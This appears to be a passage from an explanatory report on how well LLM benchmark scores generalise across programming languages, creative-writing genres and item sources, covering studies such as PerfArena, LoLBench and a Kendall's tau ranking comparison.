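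Stronger models' scores differ much less between popular languages, at least on short problems. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models scored only 1 to 2 points higher in Python than in Java. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that models often did about as well in less common languages, such as Lua and Julia, as in Python and Java. They did clearly worse in Gleam and MoonBit, which have so little public code that models have had almost nothing to learn from.

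The most recent results come from *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which finished testing in November 2026. It tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven programming languages. The failure rate ranged only from 2.6% in TypeScript to 4.2% in C++. For 89.7% of model-problem pairs, the result was the same in all seven languages.

The best and worst languages differ by only 1.6 points, so an unbalanced suite can change the average score only slightly. The language mixes of the two code-editing benchmarks discussed earlier are at least 0.65 away from real use, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Even at a distance of 1, the average score of these 13 models would be off by at most 1.6 points.

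This good news has limits. The test didn't include Go or Rust, where Ivanova and colleagues found some of the largest drops. The LeetCode problems are public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. And when models solve nearly everything, their scores can't differ much between languages.

Rua and colleagues also set ten longer programs, for which only 59.2% of the combinations had the same result in every language. That doesn't prove that language mattered more, because each model had only one attempt per program and language. Even if language made no difference, a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get the same result in all seven languages less than 2% of the time.

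A gap can also disappear on one measure but remain on another. Rua and colleagues ranked the models by how fast their correct LeetCode programs ran, and those rankings changed between languages more than chance would explain. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra in the other five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash was second in C++ but tenth in Python. A Python-heavy suite's imbalance therefore matters to someone who needs fast C++ code, even though someone who cares only whether the code works could ignore it.

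Large software projects seem to produce larger gaps between languages, but these gaps are hard to interpret because the tasks differ by language. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long development tasks, the best agent completed 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best results in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent completed a TypeScript task. Yet on average, agents passed a larger share of the required new tests in C/C++ (48.5%) and Rust (46.3%) than in Python (31.7%).

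*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Models passed about 38% of the tests for programs originally written in Go or Rust, but 28% for those in C or C++. The paper attributes the gap to the greater complexity of the C and C++ programs, which include FFmpeg, a large video-processing program. The ranking of models was similar across languages.

Unfamiliar languages can still separate models that look equal elsewhere. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, which has only a handful of single-character commands. In earlier tests, models solved nearly all the same problems in Python or JavaScript.

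| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified (Python projects) | Four strange languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, then tested the result, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29. An agent that can use a language it knows to produce code in one it doesn't will have smaller gaps between languages, but only if the user's setup allows this.

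Sharma and colleagues use languages like Brainfuck, which nobody needs a model to write at work, as a substitute for the private languages and tools that companies build for themselves. A good Python score is weak evidence that a model will do well in a company's own language, however well current models do in Java and TypeScript.

### Literary genre

There is much less evidence for creative writing. Diddee and colleagues looked at how well benchmarks cover each genre, but not at how well models write in each. Without evidence that models write better in some genres than in others, uneven coverage isn't enough to show that a score is misleading.

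Scoring makes the differences hard to measure. Diddee and colleagues scored models on several of the collections of user requests in their index by how often a model's answer beat one from a fixed reference model, Ministral 8B. If Ministral writes unusually poor historical fiction, every other model will look good at it. A fairer test would have models write the same plot in several genres and have readers judge the stories by a common standard.

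Even without such a test, we can work out how much a model's scores would have to differ between genres to cause a given error. If a suite's mix of genres were 0.2 away from what a user needed, its score could be off by 3 points only if the model scored at least 15 points higher on its best genre than on its worst.

### Why even coverage is not enough

Equal numbers of items don't guarantee an accurate score. The model that solves 80% of Python tasks and 60% of Go tasks would score 70% on an evenly split suite. For a team whose work is 90% Python, the right figure is 78%, which is what the model scores on the lopsided suite in the first example.

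A suite can also be even on the facet the auditor checked but very uneven on another. Berriche and colleagues sorted the questions in eight cybersecurity benchmarks into those that test knowledge and those that require analysis. In four of the benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge. Such a benchmark could have 100 questions each on malware, encryption and phishing and still give little idea of whether a model can investigate an attack.

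Faulty scoring can distort a score more than any imbalance. RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. A facet audit would have correctly counted all of those questions as relevant, because the fault was in the scoring. It would also count coding items as relevant even if their tests were too weak to catch bad code.

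### Ranking models on items about the same subject

Diddee and colleagues separately tested whether different items for the same use case rank models in the same order. They chose use cases that already have a dedicated test, such as NutriBench for estimating nutrition from descriptions of meals. For each one, they ranked eight models on the dedicated test and again on the items BenchBrowser retrieved. They kept only the use cases where people had rated the retrieved items at least partially relevant on average.

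They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which checks each pair of models to see whether the same one is ahead in both rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eight models make 28 pairs. If two rankings put 21 pairs in the same order and 7 in reverse order, τ is (21 − 7)/28 = 0.5. τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

A ranking from a few dozen items is partly luck, so two rankings can differ even if the items measure the same thing. To allow for this, Diddee and colleagues drew random samples from each dedicated test, with as many items as the search had retrieved. They repeated this 50 times and averaged two figures:

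- **τ_ret** compares the ranking on the retrieved items with the ranking on a sample from the dedicated test.
- **τ_gold** compares the ranking on the whole dedicated test with the ranking on a sample from it.

The divergence is τ_gold − τ_ret. If samples from the dedicated test typically agreed with the whole test at 0.8, but the retrieved items agreed with such samples at 0.2, the divergence would be 0.6.

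This correction is slightly too small, because τ_ret compares two rankings that are both based on few items, while in τ_gold only one of them is. Even a second random sample from the dedicated test would therefore show some divergence. Diddee and colleagues also compared pairs of samples, which is a fairer baseline, and for most use cases the result was close to τ_gold. The large divergences are therefore probably not due to sample size alone.

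For some use cases, the retrieved items gave a similar ranking of the models to the dedicated test, but for others τ_ret was near zero or negative, so at least as many pairs of models switched order as kept it.

These figures may be unreliable because Diddee and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the retrieved items. They wrote five search phrases for each use case. In their appendix, they first describe picking the phrase that retrieved the most relevant items, but later describe picking, for each model, the phrase whose items that model did best on. If the later account is correct, two models could have answered different questions, and the ranking would depend partly on which model got the easier set.

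After reading the items, Diddee and colleagues suggest three causes for the reversals:

- **Format and scoring.** Multiple-choice questions on Hinduism reward different things from items that ask a model to complete a passage. Some retrieved sets could also mix accuracy with win rates, so a model's rank would depend on how many items of each kind the search found.
- **Different meanings of the same words.** For "solving puzzles", an item from the dedicated test lists objects in a row and asks how many of those to the right of a pencil are not gold. A retrieved item is from someone who wants help with their first crossword.
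- **Recalling a fact or applying it in context.** The example for "writing programs" sets a HumanEval task beside a request that involves a coding question in a job interview. It isn't a very good example, because the HumanEval task also requires applied work.

Nobody has tested these causes by changing one while keeping the rest of an item the same. But another of Diddee and colleagues' results fits with the idea that scoring matters. On 58 subjects where every benchmark marks answers only as right or wrong, models' scores on the retrieved items correlated fairly strongly with their scores on the dedicated tests.

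The choice of models probably made reversals more likely. All eight have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so differences in size couldn't dominate the rankings. A set that ranged from tiny models to GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have produced more stable rankings.

The experiment compared items from different sources, not items in different languages or genres, so it doesn't show that uneven coverage of a facet changes rankings. It is more useful as a warning that if a benchmark builder fills a gap by adding Go items that are scored differently from the Python ones, the ranking may change because of the scoring rather than the language. It is safer to pose the existing Python problems in Go too, with the same tests, as Ivanova and colleagues did.
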